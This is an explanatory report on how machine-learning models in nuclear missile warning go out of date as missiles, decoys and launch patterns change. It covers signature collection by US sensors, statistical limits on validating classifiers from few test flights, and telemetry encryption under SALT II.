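# Keeping nuclear attack detection models current as missiles, decoys and launch patterns change

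## How missile warning works and how its training data go out of date

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and people that detects missile launches around the world and works out within minutes whether any of them is an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War so that their leaders would have time to respond before the warheads landed. Almost everything such a system detects is harmless to the country that runs it. This benign background includes satellite launches, missile tests, research rockets, missiles fired in other countries' wars, and sunlight reflecting off clouds.

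Software does much of the sorting, using signatures, which are the measurable patterns a sensor records from a missile, such as infrared brightness over time or radar return. In the older method, engineers write the rules themselves, such as "if a plume brightens this fast and lasts this long, report a missile of this type." In machine learning, they give a program many labelled signatures, and the program fits its own rule to them. Both methods depend on a signature library, a stored set of labelled examples, and both go out of date when real launches stop resembling those examples. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that nuclear operations have used rule-based automation for decades and that it often performs poorly in novel situations. Learned models have the same weakness, but it is harder to spot because it lies in the training data.

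### From launch to warning

An intercontinental missile burns its engines for only a few minutes. During this boost phase, its exhaust is hot enough for satellites to detect with short-wave infrared sensors. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) lists this detection among the main services that space provides to nuclear forces. The American satellites belong to the Defense Support Program, which dates from the 1970s, and the newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). A control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado merges their data into reports. One satellite gives only the direction of a plume, but if two view it from different angles, the station can fix its position in three dimensions.

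When the engines cut out, the plume disappears and a much cooler object coasts on through space. Radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England pick it up once it rises above their horizon. They detect radio waves reflected off the object, whereas the satellites detect heat from the exhaust. Confirming an event with both kinds of sensor is called dual phenomenology, and it is the main technical safeguard against a false alarm. Its value depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given hour the satellites have a one in a thousand chance of producing a false attack report, and the radars have the same. The chance of both together is one in a million if the errors are independent, but it may be not much lower than one in a thousand if a single fault can cause both.

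Operators then have to check the reports and establish the type, number, origin and targets of the incoming weapons, a task known as attack characterization. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, judges whether North America is under attack. Meanwhile, officers connect senior commanders, and eventually the president, in a series of conferences. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) puts the total warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and at only minutes for some submarine-launched and regional missiles. According to Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, American planners estimated that a launch in response needs at least five minutes of a thirty-minute flight. That leaves at most 25 minutes for detection, assessment, communication and the decision.

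### How much error the system accepts

The most detailed public account of the procedure is SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction that US Strategic Command, which commands the country's nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom of information request. The institute's director, Peter Hayes (not to be confused with Peter L. Hays), published a close reading, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, in July 2026. He cautions that Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction and modernised much of the equipment, but he thinks the basic design still holds.

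Strategic Command divides warning into three roles:

- Detection means picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference, and from the known satellites.
- Discrimination means working out which of those events threaten the United States or its interests, from features such as location and direction of flight.
- Notification means sending the results to command centres.

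Each role has an anomalous report rate, which operators can adjust, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Detection illustrates why. Software might score each infrared event and report those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches fainter plumes but also reports more glare, while a higher one reports less glare but misses some missiles. Engineers choose the threshold using old data, so if the data change, the same threshold gives different error rates.

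The balance between speed and accuracy depends on who needs the warning. Strategic warning serves the president and allied governments. Strategic Command says there is "little room for error" in it and requires information that is timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. Theatre warning serves forces in the field who may be minutes from impact. Commanders there have adopted what they call "assured" warning, in which they give priority to the fastest report and accept more false ones. In peacetime an operator has to take two separate actions to release a theatre report, and in a crisis the site commander may cut that to one.

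The same satellites and the same station at Buckley feed warnings to both theatre commanders and the president. A model that suits theatre commanders would raise too many alarms for the president, and one tuned for the president might be too slow or too cautious for a battery commander in the Gulf. Operators also assign a type, and Strategic Command treats a wrong type in the final report as an error in its own right, because the type triggers particular actions higher up.

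Hayes is impatient with the constant demand for "unambiguous" information, which he thinks may border on delusion given how degraded real sensor data tend to be. A learned model makes this difficulty obvious because it normally returns a probability, and someone has to decide whether 0.93 counts as yes. Nobody outside the system can say how well it works now. Hayes reproduces counts from a 1985 thesis showing that the number of conferences to evaluate possible threats had grown fourfold since the late 1970s and that six events had escalated to a threat assessment conference. He found no comparable figures for today.

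### What officials have disclosed about machine learning

A learned model could help with all three roles. In detection, it could separate plumes from glare. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a US Navy officer's master's thesis, proposed a similar use, automatic target recognition that would catch false positives before they start a crisis, by analogy with the models used to interpret medical scans. In discrimination, a model could identify the type of missile from its brightness curve, estimate where it is heading, or sort radar tracks into warheads, spent rocket stages and debris. In notification, it could combine infrared and radar reports into a single assessment. This last use needs particular care because dual phenomenology relies on the two kinds of data being assessed independently, and a single model could misinterpret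 both in the same way.

Missile warning is already partly automated. Hays writes that by the 1970s the Defense Support Program used automated infrared signature recognition to tell plumes from clutter. The main recent change is a new ground system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). According to Space Operations Command, the branch of the Space Force that runs the satellites, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's data processing for operations on 23 September 2025. Space Systems Command, which buys the equipment, says the software improves sensor processing, extends tracking and detects threats faster. Its announcement doesn't mention machine learning or artificial intelligence, but the software may still use them, since a press release need not describe the method.

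In April 2025 Space Systems Command awarded the company SciTec $259 million for further FORGE processing. The month before, DefenseScoop (2025) had reported that the next generation of infrared satellites was due to begin launching in 2026, with an interim ground system to operate the first two.

Official statements about machine learning mostly describe intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command "will use" it to speed up human decision-making. He also promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, and "informing" seems to cover warning. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, a later commander, Correll, said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating new technologies and that AI would not replace humans for key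 decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a plan in a 2022 Pentagon strategy to link nuclear command and control with a joint command network that relies on AI to interpret incoming data.

Hays adds that the military is exploring AI to integrate sensors and reject false positives such as space debris and solar reflections, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using it to tell missile trajectories apart in clutter. He also reports that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of nuclear command. Hayes assumes that AI applications "no doubt" already supplement the warning system, but he cites no source.

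The public record contains experiments, intentions and some new software whose methods are undisclosed. It neither confirms nor rules out that a trained model classifies launches in the operational strategic warning chain. Because there is no public record of how such a model has performed in service, any conclusions about how it would go out of date have to come from the physics of missiles and from how machine learning behaves elsewhere.

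### Four ways the data can change

Write x for the sensor data from an event and y for its correct label, such as "ballistic missile" or "space launch". The training examples follow some joint probability distribution p(x, y), and the events that arrive in service follow another. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. Since

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y),

the difference can enter through different factors, and the remedy depends on which.

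Covariate shift changes p(x) and leaves p(y|x) alone. Suppose an army moves a familiar missile to a new base far to the north. The satellites now view the plume at a lower angle, against snow instead of desert. The correct label is the same, but the model has few or no training examples of such views and has to extrapolate. Changes to the warning system can also cause covariate shift. Space Operations Command intends FORGE to process data from satellites in several kinds of orbit, and a plume measured from low orbit will look different from one measured from 36,000 kilometres up.

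Prior shift changes p(y), the relative frequency of the classes, while each class keeps its usual appearance. Commercial spaceflight is the obvious case. Operators placed about 100 satellites a year in orbit between 2000 and 2010 and more than 2,800 in 2023, on the count of Fetter and Sankaran. (Rocket launches rose far less, since one rocket may carry dozens of satellites, and it is the rockets that a warning system detects.) The effect follows from Bayes' rule:

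p(missile|x) / p(space launch|x) = [p(x|missile) / p(x|space launch)] × [p(missile) / p(space launch)].

Suppose a model rates an ambiguous plume as equally likely to be a missile or a space launch. If space launches then triple while missile launches stay constant, the odds that the plume is a missile fall from 1:1 to 1:3, and the correct probability falls from 50% to 25%. Anyone who knows the new frequencies can make this correction without retraining the model. But nobody knows the frequency of attacks, and it would rise sharply in a crisis.

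Concept shift changes p(y|x) because the same sensor reading now means something different. For example, if a country fits nuclear warheads to a regional missile that previously carried only conventional ones, the plume and track stay the same, but the correct label changes from "conventional" to "possibly nuclear". Better sensors cannot reveal this change, so the new label has to come from intelligence. Prior shift also changes p(y|x), as the formula shows, but a recount of launches is enough to correct for it.

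Finally, y may need a new value. For example, in an opening statement at a March 2026 hearing, a politician claimed that China has flown a missile able to drop nuclear warheads from orbit "with virtually no warning" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The statement includes no sensor data. An ordinary classifier trained on ballistic missiles and space launches assigns probabilities that add up to one across its existing labels. It will therefore classify an orbital weapon under one of those labels, perhaps with high confidence, unless its designers have used open-set recognition, which allows the answer "none of the known classes".

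Real changes rarely keep to one type. A new booster on a new vehicle at a new site could bring all four at once.

### When an opponent makes the change

Growth in commercial launches is natural drift. Rocket companies have no interest in how their plumes look to operators at Buckley. The change arrives over months or years and shows up in the daily data, so last month's errors are a fair guide to next month's.

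An average over past changes is a poor guide to an opponent's next one, because he chooses what to change. He may pick whichever feasible weapon or action the model handles worst. The relevant quantity is therefore the model's largest error over all the distributions he could produce, and the defender has to guess the limits of that set.

The attacker also chooses when the data change. If he holds back a new missile or launch pattern until the day of an attack, software that monitors peacetime data for drift will find none, and the first sample from the new distribution will be the attack. Falcone and colleagues made this point about cyber weapons, which states have good reason to hide until they are ready to use them. It applies only partly to missiles, because missiles need flight tests, which other countries can observe.

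Physics and motive also limit what an opponent can do, which narrows the worst case without measuring how bad it could be. A rocket that carries a warhead across an ocean has to release a great deal of heat, so its designers can shorten or alter the plume but cannot remove it. Engineers make many changes for reasons other than fooling a warning model. For example, they build gliders and decoys to get past missile defences, which shifts the data as a side effect. A government that fears retaliation also has little to gain from making a harmless launch look like an attack.

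### Attack labels without attacks

No country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at another. Aircraft dropped the two nuclear weapons used in war, both in 1945. A model trained to recognise a nuclear missile attack therefore has no recorded example of one, and every item labelled "attack" in its training data comes from a test flight, a simulation or an assumption. One such assumption might be that two hundred missiles rising together would look like one test launch repeated two hundred times.

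Falcone and colleagues see the shortage of real launch data as the main obstacle to machine learning in early warning. Because launches are infrequent, they argue, developers will have to train models on simulations based on intelligence about foreign missiles. If the intelligence is wrong, the model will be wrong too, and there may be too few real launches to reveal the error. They give the hypothetical example of a model trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles, which might misclassify a new North Korean one. They ran no experiment, but this kind of error is common in machine learning.

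Their premise about scarcity has weakened since 2023 for some kinds of missile. Crews at Buckley see between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, according to a November 2025 video cited by Hayes. In recent wars the daily number may reach the hundreds. Those launches supply many real signatures, but mostly of shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads, and none from a strategic nuclear attack.

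Launch records can be used to estimate how often a model raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss an attack, because they contain no real attacks. Suppose a warning centre records 20 harmless launches a day, about 7,300 a year, and a model classifies none of them as an attack. If the events are independent, and if next year's launches resemble last year's, one can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below roughly 3 in 7,300, or one in 2,400 launches. Distribution shift breaks the second assumption. A program that answered "no attack" every time would also have a perfect record to date. Falcone and colleagues worry that a long run of such correct answers will lead operators to think a system is more accurate than it is.

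Simulations and test flights are not equally good substitutes for real attacks. If a simulation uses a mistaken estimate of a missile, all its examples will share that error, and training on more of them will not correct it. A test flight provides measurements of a real missile, but the missile usually flies alone, on a date and route its owner chose.

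## Collecting the signatures of foreign missiles

A foreign test flight is usually the best source of data on a long-range missile for a warning model, and the United States has only one chance to record each flight. Agencies have to learn that a test is coming, move aircraft and ships into place, measure a flight that lasts about half an hour, and then identify what flew. Most of what the public knows about this work comes from veterans, declassified histories and short official fact sheets. No agency has published an error rate for the labels its analysts assign.

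### Getting warning of a test

The alert comes from the Defense Special Missile and Aerospace Center (DEFSMAC), a watch centre at National Security Agency headquarters in Maryland. The Pentagon created it in 1964. Officials had grown tired of receiving several fragmentary and sometimes contradictory reports on the same launch, according to *Intelligence Center Tracks Missile Launches Worldwide 24/7* (Richelson, 2014). The centre was to watch foreign missile activity around the clock, alert and direct the military's collectors, and report on data that reached it within 72 hours of an event. It owned no sensors. *In the Forefront of Foreign Missile and Space Intelligence* (Bernard, 2012) sums up its mission as "Forecast–Alert–Report".

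According to a declassified history released by the Department of Defense, signals intercepted from the test ranges were the only reliable way in the early 1960s to warn collectors that a launch was imminent. Analysts could also use public notices. A 1980 DEFSMAC report listed by Richelson covers China's announcement that it was reopening a closed area of the Pacific after a missile test.

These cues come from preparations at a test range, so collectors are most likely to be in place for a test that takes long preparation at a familiar site. A crew firing at short notice from an operational silo might produce far fewer cues. This is an inference, but it suggests that the timing of collector deployments biases the signature library towards long-prepared tests at familiar sites.

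### Recording the flight

The War Zone's *Chasing Soviet Missiles in the Cobra Ball From a Desolate Rock* describes one mission of the Cobra Ball, a converted jet full of cameras and radio receivers that flew from Shemya, an island at the end of the Aleutian chain. Robert Hopkins, who wrote the article, was a copilot on the aircraft from 1987 to 1990. Many sorties came back with nothing because the Soviets did not launch or the signs had been ambiguous. On this mission, the aircraft circled off the Kamchatka peninsula for nearly four hours and refuelled before the crew learned that an SS-18, a large Soviet intercontinental missile, was on its way and that its warheads would arrive in 28 minutes.

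The pilot climbed to about 35,000 feet to put less air between the cameras and the objects. He had to hold altitude to within 50 feet and speed to within two knots, because analysts could locate the falling objects only as precisely as they could locate the aircraft. The re-entry lasted less than a minute. While the recorders ran, the copilot traced the streaks on his side window with a grease pencil. The results went to the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio.

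The crew heard the missile's name, "SS-18 Mod 5", before the aircraft had measured anything. The name must have come from other evidence, perhaps the launch site or the intercepted signals, and the crew's recordings would then have been filed under that name. This is a sound way to label data, since the label doesn't depend on the signature that a model will later learn from. But if the name is wrong, good measurements are filed under the wrong missile.

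The Cobra Ball recorded only the end of that flight, so other sensors have to record the rest. Bernard writes that test data was very difficult to collect from the many Soviet ranges deep inland, but that the impact area on Kamchatka allowed some access.

Infrared satellites can observe missiles launched from operational bases as well as test ranges, but only during the boost phase, because they lose the missile when its engines stop. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System* lists technical intelligence as one of the satellites' official purposes. According to a programme brochure reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the satellites characterise infrared signatures so that operators can identify later events quickly. Brightness depends on viewing angle, since a long plume shows a larger area from the side than from the front. A satellite in a fixed position above the equator will view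 all launches made in the same direction from one test site at nearly the same angle.

Cobra Dane, a radar on Shemya with an antenna 29 metres across, takes over once the missile is in space. According to the U.S. Space Force's *COBRA DANE Radar* (2020), it records both the path and the radar signature of objects above the atmosphere and in the early part of re-entry. Its single face points west, so it covers fewer directions than the multi-faced warning radars (CSIS, *Cobra Dane*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Cobra Dane* lists its targets as tests into Kamchatka and the Pacific, and its operating band as 1,215 to 1,400 megahertz. The width of that band limits the detail it can record, because a radar can separate two points along its line of sight only if they are at least c/2B apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. For 185 megahertz this is about 80 centimetres,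 which is coarse for an object perhaps two metres long.

Cobra King, a pair of radars on the ship *Howard O. Lorenzen*, can get closer and collect finer detail. Its S-band radar searches large volumes of sky and tracks many objects, while its X-band radar collects high-resolution data on those of interest, according to *Cobra King*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). *Cobra Judy Replacement Legacy Continues*, in Microwaves & RF, reports that the previous ship's X-band radar could collect data on only one object at a time. Its crew therefore had to choose between a warhead and an object flying beside it.

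A ship needs days to cross an ocean. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RC-135S Cobra Ball*, the Cobra Ball aircraft can reach any part of the world within 24 hours and covers both boost and re-entry, but the Air Force has only three.

All this equipment is stationed where missile tests end, but most Russian missiles fired at the United States would cross the Arctic. Warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and England would track them at a wavelength of about 70 centimetres, whereas Cobra Dane uses about 23 centimetres and X-band radars use about three. The same warhead returns a different echo at each wavelength, so engineers have to convert a test signature before adding it to a warning radar's library. They do this with a model of the warhead's shape, which they can only estimate. Tests of single missiles also don't show how a salvo would look to the sensors. In a salvo, plumes could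 be close enough to blur together in a satellite image, and each radar would have less time to track each object because there would be so many.

### Working out what flew

Between engine cut-off and re-entry, almost nothing acts on the object except gravity, so its position and velocity at one moment, six numbers in all, determine the rest of its path. Analysts find the six numbers that best fit the radar measurements, then calculate the path forward to the impact point and back to engine cut-off. The satellites record the exhaust's brightness during powered flight. It drops when one stage burns out and rises when the next ignites, so analysts can count the stages and time each burn.

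To estimate the rocket itself, analysts work back from its speed. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a stage adds

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁),

where vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ the mass at ignition and m₁ the mass at burnout. Take a stage with an exhaust speed of 2.5 kilometres per second that weighs four times as much full as empty. It adds 3.47 kilometres per second. A stage with a less energetic propellant, at 2.3 kilometres per second, and a lighter casing, so that the ratio is 4.5, adds 3.46. The two rockets have different propellants and structures, and may well have different plumes, but a radar track alone could hardly tell them apart.

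Analysts settle these ties with other evidence, such as photographs, the spectrum of the plume, or telemetry if they can read it. The payload is also unknown, and a missile that flies a long way with a light test payload may have a much shorter range with a real warhead.

The National Air and Space Intelligence Center (NASIC), which grew out of the Foreign Technology Division, does much of this work for the United States. The National Security Space Road Map's *COBRA DANE* says the division received Cobra Dane's data for "reduction and analysis". NASIC's *National Air and Space Intelligence Center* (2012) said the center was responsible for land-based ballistic missiles with ranges of 1,000 kilometres or more, and listed separate groups for signatures and for missiles. Its current profile, also titled *National Air and Space Intelligence Center*, describes its intelligence on foreign threats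 as "authoritative, engineering-level". NASIC works on its periodic public missile report with a committee that includes naval and army intelligence, the Missile and Space Intelligence Center and Strategic Command. None of these bodies has explained publicly how analysts settle disagreements about a missile's type, or how often they later change a label.

### Filing the result

In January 2008 the Department of Defense (2008) ordered its components to make all their signatures available through a shared pool. Submitters had to tag each signature to a common standard, keep control of its classification, and record that reviewers had checked whether it could be shared with other countries. The Defense Intelligence Agency was to run a single point of access at each security level.

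The Department of Defense's *Management of Intelligence Mission Data (IMD) in DoD Acquisition* (2013) replaced that order and put signatures under a wider heading, intelligence mission data, which also covers radio emissions and the performance of foreign weapons. It also required every programme that depends on such data to assess how gaps in them would affect the system's capabilities. In 2008 officials defined a signature as something that "consistently re-occurs and uniquely identifies" a piece of equipment or an event. In 2013 they dropped "uniquely" but kept the requirement that a signature recur, which nobody can check for a missile that has flown only once.

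Public sources do not show whether the strategic warning system draws on this pool. There is better evidence that collected signatures are used in missile defence software. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* quotes a manager of Cobra Judy, the earlier radar ship, who called its data critical to developing shoot-down algorithms. Romano reports in *Air Force's new maritime radar becomes operational* that Cobra King's data also go to the Missile Defense Agency.

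### What American missiles can supply

The United States can measure its own missiles whenever it chooses to launch them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Research Sat Tracks Minuteman Booster* describes how, in August 2007, a research satellite called NFIRE (Near Field Infrared Experiment) observed a modified Minuteman II launched from California. The Missile Defense Agency wanted to understand exhaust plumes better, particularly how to tell the plume from the rocket's body.

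This was valuable because the engineers already knew the propellant, masses and trajectory. They could feed these into a plume simulation and compare its output with what the satellite recorded. Any disagreement came from an error in the simulation or the sensor. Operators also check radars against known objects. Cobra King's testers used balloon-borne metal spheres, whose echo they could calculate, along with satellites and two American intercontinental missiles.

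Simulating a foreign missile requires both the physics and a description of the missile. Tests like NFIRE's improve only the physics, so the description still depends on intelligence. Training a classifier on Minuteman plumes labelled "Minuteman" helps it recognise Minutemen, which is of limited use when the warning system has to identify a launch as Russian, Chinese or North Korean.

### How much a few flights can prove

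Suppose a model has a true miss rate p for one type of missile. The chance that it recognises n independent flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is good for large n and a little pessimistic for small n.

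| Flights, all recognised | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twelve flights would make a respectable test programme, but a model that recognised every one of them might still miss a fifth of the missiles in an attack. It would have to recognise about 300 flights of the same type, without a miss, to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1%. By the Army's count, the Cobra Judy ship completed 558 missions in more than 31 years. Even if each mission had recorded one flight and they had covered only 20 missile types, that would be about 28 flights per type, enough to show only that the model misses no more than roughly 10%.

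The calculation also assumes that engineers test the model on flights that were not in its training data. With only twelve flights, they can hardly spare any for testing alone. They could train on eleven and test on the twelfth, and repeat this until they have tested on every flight, but the twelve resulting models would share most of their training data.

The larger difficulty is that flights of one type are not independent. They tend to leave from the same site in the same direction, with missiles from the same factory, and the same few sensors record them. A model that recognises the first will probably recognise the others for the same reasons, and may fail on all of them if the missile flies from somewhere else. Statisticians often express this with a correlation ρ between observations, which reduces n to an effective number of about

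n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, twelve flights are equivalent to about two independent ones, and the bound rises from 22% to 78%. More flights barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Engineers would learn more from one flight launched from a new site or seen by a different sensor than from another dozen from the usual range.

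### A launch everyone expected

On 31 August 1998 North Korea launched a rocket that flew over Japan. The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Update* (1998) reports that American intelligence agencies had anticipated a launch. U.S. Department of State officials said they had identified the missile, a two-stage design they called the Taepodong-1, in the early 1990s.

The physicist David Wright modelled the Taepodong 1 two days after its test flight. In *Taepodong 1 test flight* (1998), he took it to be a Nodong missile with a modified Scud on top, and calculated a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres with a one-tonne payload, depending on the weight of the casing and the fuel. Officials also described it at first as a two-stage missile. According to the South China Morning Post's *Unguided missile crisis*, they changed their account to a failed satellite launch with a three-stage rocket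 after North Korea announced that it had launched a satellite.

The third stage was a small solid-fuel motor. Walpole (1998), in *North Korea's Taepo Dong Launch and Some Implications*, acknowledged that American intelligence had not anticipated it. It greatly increased the missile's estimated range. Furniss put the range of the two-stage version at 1,500 to 2,200 kilometres and attributed an estimate of 5,950 kilometres for the three-stage version to the Defense Department. The Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Launches Staged Rocket That Overflies Japanese Territory* cites an official who put the three-stage range at 3,500 kilometres with an unspecified payload. The published estimates for the three-stage version therefore differed by a factor of 1.7, even after the flight had settled the number of stages.

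In *Reinforce the Gates*, Spadiliero (2026) treats the launch as proof that American intelligence had badly underestimated North Korea. A 1995 estimate had predicted that for 15 years no new country would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. In July 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that such threats were developing faster than the agencies thought, and Spadiliero thinks the commission was proved right.

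That verdict is too simple. North Korea did not flight-test an intercontinental missile until 2017, well after the 15 years had ended. The Rumsfeld commission hadn't foreseen the third stage either. The agencies could also overestimate North Korea's progress. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Holds to Assessment of Ballistic Missile Threat to U.S* reports that in 1998 the CIA thought North Korea could deploy a larger missile, the Taepodong-2, in "a few years". That missile first flew in 2006 and failed within about a minute.

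For a signature library, the broad forecast matters less than the missile's configuration, which the analysts got wrong. If a warning model in 1998 had included a Taepodong-1 entry based on the official estimate, the entry would have described two burns followed by a cold object on a path ending within about 2,000 kilometres. The real rocket would have matched that description for the first few minutes and then behaved in a way the entry didn't cover. The Taepodong-1 never flew again, so its whole flight record is one failed satellite launch, which is a poor basis for any entry labelled "ballistic missile".

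Walpole also called foreign assistance fundamental to the missile threat. A government that buys or copies a motor may fit it to a missile without the earlier tests that would have alerted observers.

### How to record what analysts do not know

The simplest way to keep such uncertainty visible in a library is to attach a confidence rating to each part of an entry and record its source. For the Taepodong-1, "first stage derived from the Nodong" and "no third stage" were both inferences, but the second rested mainly on nobody having seen a third stage. Neither Pentagon directive requires a confidence rating for a label, although the detailed tagging standards may. Engineers can also use the ratings directly in training. If analysts are 70% sure that a flight was type A and 30% that it was type B, the model can learn from those proportions instead of the single label "A", which makes it less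 likely to assign near-certainty to something the analysts doubted. The entry should also record whether a person or a model assigned the label, because a model retrained on its own labels will learn its own mistakes.

The date of an entry matters because missiles change while keeping the same name. The "Mod 5" in Hopkins's account is a later version of the SS-18, and an entry based on an early version might describe it badly. If the maintainers date each revision of an entry and keep the old ones, they can find every model trained on an entry they have since corrected, even if replacing those models takes much longer.

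They can also store several candidate models of one missile:

p(x | Taepodong-1) = w₁ p(x | two stages) + w₂ p(x | three stages),

where x is the sensor data and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one. Suppose analysts had given the three-stage version a weight of only 0.1. If the satellites then recorded a late flare that was 50 times as likely with three stages as with two, the odds would become 5 to 0.9 and the probability of three stages would rise to 85%. With a weight of zero, no flare could ever have raised it.

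Analysts could list dozens of variants for every foreign missile, but each one they add makes an unrelated launch more likely to match by accident. For example, a Taepodong-1 with a third stage looks more like a satellite launcher, so allowing for that variant makes more harmless launches ambiguous. The weights given to the variants are also guesses, at least until the missile flies.

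## Using tests that are encrypted, concealed or staged

A country that flight-tests a missile has some control over how much others learn from the test. It can encrypt the data the missile transmits, fly the missile where foreign radars cannot track it, or test only some of its capabilities. It could also stage a flight to mislead observers, although public evidence of this is limited. Each practice causes a different fault in a signature library.

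### What a missile transmits

During a test flight, instruments on board the missile measure its performance and radio the results to receivers on land or at sea. These transmissions are called telemetry. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists acceleration, temperatures and stage separation times as typical measurements. Engineers may also measure pressures and fuel flow, and record when the missile releases each warhead.

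A warning model cannot rely on telemetry, because a missile fired in war need not transmit any. Telemetry is useful earlier, when analysts build the missile's library entry, because it gives them the timings, thrusts and mass ratios they need to simulate the missile.

Acceleration is especially informative. Suppose a stage has constant thrust F, starts with mass m₀ and burns propellant at a constant rate ṁ. Its acceleration from thrust after t seconds is

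a(t) = F / (m₀ − ṁt), so 1/a(t) = m₀/F − (ṁ/F)t.

Thrust equals the mass flow rate ṁ times the exhaust speed vₑ, so a plot of 1/a against time, where a is the acceleration, is a straight line with slope −1/vₑ. If the acceleration rises from 20 to 71 metres per second squared in 90 seconds, the exhaust speed is about 2.5 kilometres per second. An analyst can therefore tell apart two rockets that reach the same final speed with different propellants, without knowing either one's mass.

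The same method works on payloads. Many long-range missiles carry a small powered stage, often called a bus, that releases the warheads one at a time. When the bus drops a warhead of mass w from a total mass M while its thrust stays the same, its acceleration jumps from a₁ to a₂, and

w/M = 1 − a₁/a₂.

A jump from 0.50 to 0.54 metres per second squared means the warhead made up about 7% of the total mass. To convert that percentage to kilograms, the analyst needs one mass or thrust value from another source.

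### Interception and what is left without it

The National Security Agency took charge of American telemetry interception in 1959, according to *Cold War TELINT Background Part 1 of 6*, posted on RallyPoint, a website for veterans. *Cold War TELINT STONEHOUSE Part 6 of 6*, from the same series, describes two converted ships that collected telemetry and radar signatures in the 1960s and 1970s. They sailed into the Pacific several times a year, when the Americans expected Soviet tests.

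A receiver can pick up a missile's signals only once the missile rises above the receiver's horizon. For a receiver at sea level, at distance d from the launch pad, the missile must reach a height of about d²/2R, where R is the Earth's radius. At 1,000 kilometres that is 78 kilometres, by which time much of the first-stage burn may be over. A mountain site can receive signals somewhat earlier, which helps to explain why the United States valued its listening posts in northern Iran, roughly 1,000 kilometres from the Soviet range at Tyuratam. It lost them in the Iranian revolution of 1979. Receivers on Shemya could not replace them, because that island is near the end of the flight path.

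Encrypting a missile's telemetry hides the measurements, but a listener can still estimate the missile's speed along the line of sight from the frequency of the radio signal. The frequency falls as the missile moves away, by about 4.7 kilohertz for a 200-megahertz signal at 7 kilometres per second. The missile's owner can prevent this estimate too by jamming the signal, sending it in a narrow beam to a friendly receiver, or recording the measurements in a capsule to recover later.

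Radars and satellites can recover some of the rest, though less precisely. An analyst can estimate acceleration by comparing three tracked positions measured Δt apart. If each position has an independent error σ, the error in the acceleration is √6 σ/Δt². With an illustrative σ of 10 metres, the error is about 0.25 metres per second squared for positions ten seconds apart, but over 600 for positions a fifth of a second apart, which is too large to be useful. Averaging many measurements reduces the error but blurs short events such as a brief drop in thrust.

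| Quantity | What outside sensors can recover without readable telemetry |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | A smoothed estimate from tracking |
| Stage burn times | Good estimates from infrared brightness |
| Exhaust speed and mass ratio | Rough estimates, if tracking covers the burn |
| Total mass and fuel flow | Estimates that depend on an assumed size or thrust |
| Warhead release | A count of objects once radar can separate them, with approximate times if the release is in view |
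| Internal temperatures, pressures and warhead functions | Little or nothing |

These entries follow from physics, not from any published test of American sensors. The Space Review reports that substantial parts of a declassified official history of telemetry collection are still redacted, so outsiders cannot tell how much analysts recovered in practice.

### Encryption before and after SALT II

In the first strategic arms agreements, SALT I, signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites, radars and listening posts they used for verification. They didn't settle whether encryption counted as interference. According to Time, the Soviets used a complex code in July 1978 to hide data that warheads transmitted during test flights into the Pacific.

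The American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that December. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* reports that Gromyko "did not contradict" Vance's statement that repeating "the 29 July practice" would impede verification. Vance had only Gromyko's silence on the point, with no written list of what the Soviets could encrypt. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press article kept in CIA files, says the Soviets encrypted data from an SS-18 that same month, while Vance was negotiating.

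American officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Another press article, *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, reports that some aides thought CIA director Stansfield Turner had damaged the chances of a treaty by exaggerating the importance of test data.

Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. Article XV, in the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The ban on deliberate concealment covered tests, but it still allowed each side to test devices for penetrating missile defences. Article XVI did not require either side to announce single launches that stayed within its own territory, such as those from Tyuratam to Kamchatka.

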